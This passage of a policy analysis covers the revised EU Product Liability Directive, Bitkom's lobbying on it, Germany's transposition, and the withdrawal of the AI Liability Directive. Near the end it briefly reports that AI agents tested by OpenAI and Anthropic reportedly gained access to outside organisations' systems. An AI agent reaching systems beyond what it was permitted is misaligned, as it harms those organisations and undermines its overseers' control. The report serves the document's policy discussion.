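Bitkom had complained that the draft did not distinguish between embedded software, stand-alone software and software as a service. The Council and the European Parliament both included stand-alone software and AI in their positions. They also responded to the uncertainty by stating that software as a service was covered, which was the opposite of what Bitkom wanted. Member states' ambassadors approved the Council's position on 14 June 2023, and Parliament's dates from 18 October. A table that the Council presidency prepared for negotiations on 23 October compares both positions with the European Commission's proposal.

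Parliament came closer to Bitkom's view of risk by adding a passage saying that the risk of damage depends on how essential the software is to the product that contains it or is connected to it. Neither the Council's text nor the final directive includes this passage. The directive does use the Council's wording that information is not a product, so liability does not extend to the contents of e-books and media files or to mere source code.

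The Council also made most of the changes to the text on related services, meaning digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions. The Commission's draft gave only one example, traffic data for a navigation system. The Council added the examples of a health-monitoring service, temperature control for a smart fridge and a voice assistant, and excluded internet access. Under the Commission's draft, a manufacturer's recommendation of another company's service could bring that service within the manufacturer's control. The Council stated that neither recommending a brand nor making a connection technically possible is enough to do so. This partly answered Bitkom's concern about unforeseen combinations of software.

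Both institutions clarified that a company that builds a free open-source component into a commercial product is liable for defects in that component, while the volunteer who wrote it is not. This protects the developers Bitkom had expressed concern about but does not give commercial users the exemption Bitkom wanted.

Parliament wanted to compensate only the destruction or irreversible corruption of data, and only for losses of at least €1,000, while the Council kept the Commission's broader wording. The final text has no €1,000 threshold, but it reflects Parliament's point that losing data does not always cause a financial loss, for example if the owner has a backup.

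Technology associations lobbied jointly during these negotiations. On 26 October 2023, eight of them published a statement, *The Revision of the Directive on Liability for Defective Products*. The signatories included the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), BSA | The Software Alliance, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and the European Semiconductor Industry Association. Neither Bitkom nor DIGITALEUROPE, the European association to which Bitkom belongs, signed it. Bitkom's name is also missing from a joint letter of 24 May. It is unclear whether Bitkom signed another letter, dated 20 October.

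In its October statement, Bitkom accepted that software would be covered and focused on limiting the consequences. It asked for Parliament's passage on essential software and the Council's exclusion of information, copying the Council's text almost word for word. Both passages were already in the negotiating positions, so they can't have come from the statement. Bitkom also supported Parliament's €1,000 threshold for data, asked that both sides be able to demand evidence, and asked that doctors certify psychological harm. The final directive includes the last two requests in some form.

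The associations also asked, unsuccessfully, for a developer's liability to end with the software's expected lifecycle and for security flaws to count as defects only where a company had broken the law. They warned that presuming a defect because a product was complex would in effect reverse the burden of proof. The directive keeps the presumption but also requires the claimant to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

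On 24 January 2024, the ambassadors confirmed the compromise on the European Commission's proposal, and Parliament voted for it on 12 March. The directive is dated 23 October 2024.

### The new German law

The directive leaves member states little freedom to be stricter or more lenient when they transpose it. Germany's Justice Ministry presented its draft for transposing the directive on 11 September 2025, according to *Product liability extended* by the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK). Bitkom sent its comments on 10 October. It no longer asked for the exclusion of AI or stand-alone software, and it called for Germany to transpose the directive exactly, apart from the changes it wanted.

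Some of those points would have brought the German wording closer to the directive. The draft referred to changes made without the manufacturer's "Einverständnis", a loose word for agreement, whereas the directive refers to authorisation or consent. Bitkom warned that someone who altered a product might escape liability by arguing that the manufacturer had tolerated the change. It also objected that the draft made any "measure" by a public authority relevant to whether a product was defective, while the directive refers more narrowly to interventions.

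Bitkom also wanted a manufacturer's control over software to end no later than the day it discontinued the product, and liability for missing updates to apply only where another law required them. The directive instead links control to the manufacturer's ability to supply an update and includes neither limit. Under Bitkom's version, a company could have ended its responsibility for a security hole by announcing the end of support, even if people still used the product and the company could easily have fixed it. Bitkom's argument is stronger when an old program depends on components that nobody maintains, but the manufacturer may then be unable to supply an update anyway.

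Bitkom also argued for strict limits on disclosure. It said that a mere probability should not be enough to make a claim plausible, which is a stricter standard than the Federal Court of Justice applies in cartel cases. It also said that courts should identify and protect trade secrets without waiting for a request. Bitkom wanted only qualified organisations to be able to bring collective lawsuits, and it wanted them to disclose all agreements with outside funders to the court.

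The federal government sent its bill to the Bundestag in February 2026 as document 21/4297 (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had already commented on the costs for manufacturers, particularly component makers (Bundesrat, 2026). The Bundestag held its first reading on 4 March (A&O Shearman, *Germany*, 2026). Business groups continued to object to the disclosure rules, and the DIHK demanded procedural fairness (*Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Wagner submitted an expert opinion for the legal affairs committee's hearing in April (*Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, 2026).

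The Bundestag scheduled its final vote for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). That week, the governing coalition announced that the Bundestag had passed the act (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). On 1 December, Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*) reported on the German technology site ifun.de that the new rules for apps, other software and AI would apply from 9 December. An article for insurance brokers published the same day, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), gives the same date and warns that businesses' existing policies may leave gaps in cover.

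In May 2026 the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the directive's scope from products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026" to those placed on the market "after 8 December 2026". Only products placed on the market before 9 December remain under the old law, including the German cap, so under the original wording neither directive would have covered products released on that day. An AI system released earlier could still come under the new rules if a later update or its own continued learning substantially modifies it.

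## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive and Bitkom's part in it

Unlike the revised Product Liability Directive, the AI Liability Directive never reached a plenary vote in the European Parliament or a common position in the Council. Lawmakers set it aside until they had finished the AI Act, on which it depended.

In July 2024 the Commission sent both institutions a new version that matched the final AI Act. Sasdelli reports in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* that this version also placed more responsibility on companies that deploy AI systems. In September, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended broadening the rules to cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and ordinary software, and replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. In December the committee's members still disagreed about whether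 the EU needed common rules. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal as rapporteur, planned to publish a draft report in June 2025, and Parliament expected a plenary vote in February 2026.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission adopted its 2025 work programme and listed the directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, said Parliament and the Council could still persuade the Commission to keep a proposal if they were ready to do extensive work on it, according to Kroet's *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*.

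Within days, members of Parliament's internal market committee, which was advising on the file, voted to keep working on AI liability, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). But in its opinion published in May, the committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025. On 3 December, the legal affairs committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

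### Why the Commission gave up the directive

Governments had raised serious doubts well before February 2025. Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, describes their answers to a questionnaire from the Hungarian presidency of the Council. France led the opposition and had written by October 2024 that the proposal did "not seem justified" and might do more harm than good. Belgium, Czechia and Austria also had reservations, and Czechia pointed out that nobody had produced court cases showing a need for the law. Disclosure of evidence caused the most discussion, partly because Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no comparable procedure for obtaining it at a preliminary stage. Even Croatia, the Netherlands and Sweden, which were more sympathetic to the directive's aims, found it too complex.

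These objections support the Commission's stated reason, but the Commission was only predicting a deadlock. The Council had held only preliminary discussions, the Polish presidency was interested in continuing them in the first half of 2025, and Voss had not yet published a draft. The same work programme abandoned the ePrivacy Regulation, but negotiations on that had begun eight years earlier. The AI Liability Directive was less than two and a half years old, and lawmakers had spent much of that time waiting for the AI Act. The lack of agreement made the directive vulnerable, but it does not explain why the Commission gave up on it so quickly.

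Because the new product liability rules covered software and AI, governments and companies that opposed the AI Liability Directive could also question what a second directive would add. Voss acknowledged the overlap in July 2024 but thought there were enough "loopholes" to justify going ahead. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who drafted the internal market committee's opinion, disagreed. His January 2025 draft recommended rejecting the proposal, and he wanted to see the full effect of the product liability rules first, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

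The Commission's drive to simplify EU law helps explain the timing. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had criticised the burden of EU technology rules in September 2024, and the new Commission made simplification a priority. On the day of the announcement, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see EU’s AI liability law dropped* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, had pushed strongly for the withdrawal. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was "not fully invested" in defending it. According to Nannini, McGrath nevertheless defended the directive in public on the day the Commission decided to withdraw it. This is the most direct evidence of who promoted the decision inside the Commission, although it comes from press reporting, not the Commission's own records.

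Voss told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the withdrawal was "likely" due to pressure from industry lobbyists who saw any liability rules as a threat to their business models. Industry had campaigned against the directive, and the Commission's decision matched what it wanted. But Voss was inferring the connection, and he named no meeting or document that had changed the Commission's mind.

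Some observers also connected the withdrawal with the US government. On 11 February, the day the Commission adopted its programme, Vice President JD Vance criticised European technology regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Nannini reads the coincidence as a sign that the EU was moving closer to American priorities. But the speech can hardly have caused a decision that the Commission had already prepared. The member states' objections, the overlap with product liability, the simplification drive and the main industry statements all came before it. Washington may have applied pressure earlier, though the date of the speech is not evidence of that. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission but notes that the directive's prospects were already poor.

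### The industry campaign

Industry associations stepped up their opposition in the three months before the announcement. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024), published on 5 November, its director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, called the directive "simply not needed" now that product liability covered software and AI. She also backed "the many member states" questioning the proposal. DIGITALEUROPE was therefore joining existing opposition in the Council, although companies may have helped create that opposition through earlier lobbying in national capitals.

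The BDI followed on 4 December. It denied that there was a legal gap and warned that excessive liability could lead AI companies to do more than the AI Act required, at the expense of innovation. It also objected that letting potential claimants request evidence, together with the new rules of proof, would significantly change national civil law.

Eight digital lobby groups issued a joint statement on 17 January 2025, mostly about the burden of the AI Act. They added that the liability directive would create another layer of rules "that may not be necessary". Stieffatre does not name the groups in *Digital lobbies believe AI Act’s “overly complex” implementation risks penalising EU*, so it is unclear whether Bitkom was one of them.

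The most explicit demand came on 29 January, the day before the legal affairs committee held a hearing on the directive. In MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025), twelve associations urged EU policymakers to support its withdrawal. They wanted governments to implement and test the new product liability rules before considering anything further. They also argued that the directive could disrupt contracts that divide liability between companies in a supply chain. The directive covered only non-contractual claims, so it would not have changed those contracts itself, but companies might have renegotiated them if more victims had won claims.

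The coalition overstated one piece of evidence. It said an appraisal by Parliament's research service confirmed that there was no evidence of a clear legal gap. But by the coalition's own description, the appraisal found that the Commission's impact assessment did not clearly explain how the directive would interact with other proposals, such as the one on product liability. This criticism of the impact assessment does not settle whether victims face a legal gap.

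### Bitkom's own part

Bitkom, the BDI and DIGITALEUROPE did not sign the January call. The signatories included the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, the Business Software Alliance, CCIA Europe, the pharmaceutical federation EFPIA and the technology federation Orgalim. The national associations that signed were from France, Czechia and Poland. Bitkom is a member of DIGITALEUROPE, whose November statement matched Bitkom's views, but membership alone does not show that Bitkom asked for the statement or helped write it.

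Bitkom's internal overview of digital legislation, *Cheat Sheet Digitalpolitik* (2025), is better evidence of its position. The overview is dated 14 February 2025, three days after the announcement. Bitkom marked it as not for external distribution, but the German parliament's lobby register makes it public. In it, Bitkom recorded that the Commission would withdraw the directive, that Parliament was criticising the decision and that no agreement had been in sight in the Council. Bitkom considered it possible that Parliament would continue its work on the directive, but did not expect this.

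Bitkom still listed three demands: that the directive match the AI Act, that it exclude stand-alone software, and that lawmakers avoid additional liability rules. The first two would make sense only if the directive went ahead, while the third amounted to opposing it. Bitkom did not list withdrawal as a demand or claim credit for it.

In the same overview, Bitkom noted that it had sent comments on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI for the third time in January, and that it had responded to a consultation on the single market. But it mentioned no submission, meeting or joint letter in the entry on AI liability. This may mean that the directive was a low priority by then, but the overview was a summary of current legislation, not a complete record of Bitkom's lobbying.

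Bitkom welcomed the withdrawal. In heise online's *EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive*, Bitkom's Susanne Dehmel said that the AI Act and the product liability rules already provided enough legal certainty, and warned that "excessive double regulation" would burden small and medium-sized companies in particular. She had welcomed the draft directive in September 2022. Bitkom was also now relying on product liability rules from which it had tried to exclude AI and stand-alone software. It could reasonably change its argument once those rules had become law, but its earlier claim that the law had no gaps had not relied on them.

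These sources show Bitkom's position and its reaction, but no direct contribution to the Commission's decision. Direct contacts between Bitkom and the Commission cannot be ruled out, because Bitkom's entries in the EU transparency register and the Commission's published lists of meetings with lobbyists have not been checked.

### Voss's objection and the argument about fragmentation

Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He argued that it would leave companies to deal with 27 national legal systems, which would particularly hurt European start-ups, and that legal uncertainty would benefit only the largest technology companies. He also rejected the argument that the AI Act made the directive redundant. The Act is meant to prevent harm, whereas the directive would have applied only after an AI system had caused harm.

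According to Sasdelli, Voss's own political group, the centre-right European People's Party, joined the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots in rejecting the proposal in the internal market committee. Nannini reports that Voss's criticism disappeared from LinkedIn within 24 hours and assumes that party leaders had pressured him. But on 7 April Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, wrote to the Commission asking for an updated liability proposal in its next digital simplification package. They recalled that negotiators had dropped safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them.

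Nannini argues that fragmentation forces companies selling AI across the EU to deal with different national rules on evidence, causation and the burden of proof, and that large firms can afford the lawyers for this more easily than start-ups can. Nannini cites a 2020 study for Parliament, which found that companies develop different products for different countries because liability rules differ. On this view, withdrawing the directive made European law more complicated, even though the Commission presented it as simplification.

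The withdrawal left those existing differences in place, but the directive would have left many of them too. Frattone notes that companies would still have needed experts in national law under the directive, and concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. That assessment is more convincing, because the directive's main provisions were meant to help claimants. It also weakens Voss's claim that European companies were among the chief losers.

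### Claims that now depend on national law

After the withdrawal, fault-based claims over AI revert to national tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Claimants can still seek compensation, but they must prove fault and causation under those national rules, without the disclosure orders and presumptions the directive would have provided.

The withdrawal matters most for harm that the revised Product Liability Directive does not cover. Frattone lists violations of personality rights, such as damage to reputation, and purely financial losses. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, gives the examples of a generative AI tool that defames a person and a hiring tool that discriminates. It argues that neither product liability nor national law handles such cases adequately, although it thought the withdrawn directive too cautious.

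Product liability also compensates only natural persons, so a company harmed by an AI system cannot rely on it. The withdrawn directive would have made it easier for companies and other organisations, as well as individuals, to prove their claims. Claims against a business or public body that only uses an AI system, such as a hospital that ignores the instructions for a diagnostic tool, also usually depend on fault. A victim may also need a fault-based claim if the manufacturer successfully argues in its defence that the defect was undiscoverable.

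How much victims lost depends on the country. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP that victims of AI discrimination still have remedies and that national differences do not usually lead to very different outcomes. The member states' comments suggest a larger difference in the rules on evidence, since several states lacked a procedure like the one in Article 3. Courts also differ over secrecy. Frattone contrasts a 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which protected a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret, with a 2020 judgment from The Hague against an automated system for detecting welfare fraud. Someone who suspects a score is wrong may therefore have a valid claim in both countries but a better chance of proving it in one.

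### Calls for a new proposal in 2026

In April 2025 consumer and civil society groups, including the European Consumer Organisation and the Mozilla Foundation, asked Virkkunen to begin drafting new liability rules immediately. According to IPWatchdog, Virkkunen wanted the EU to implement the AI Act fully before rewriting the rules on liability. By late October 2026 the Commission had not presented a successor.

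Pressure for AI liability rules grew after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly gained access to outside organisations' systems during tests. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed demands for rules that would also apply before a product goes on sale. The revised Product Liability Directive largely excludes such incidents, because the victims are often organisations and the developer may not yet have placed the system on the market. The withdrawn directive would have offered limited help, because its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems.

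Parliament debated the question on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that covered the testing and development of AI. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "big reluctance by the Council". *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Síkela also said the AI Act and the product liability rules cover certain aspects of liability. Benifei objected in an interview that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating their victims.

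Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, argued that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. She had helped lead Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, a simplification package that weakened the Act and delayed a core part of it. The delay also affects claims for damages. National courts can use the Act's requirements to judge whether a company was careless, but a victim cannot rely on the breach of a duty that does not yet apply.
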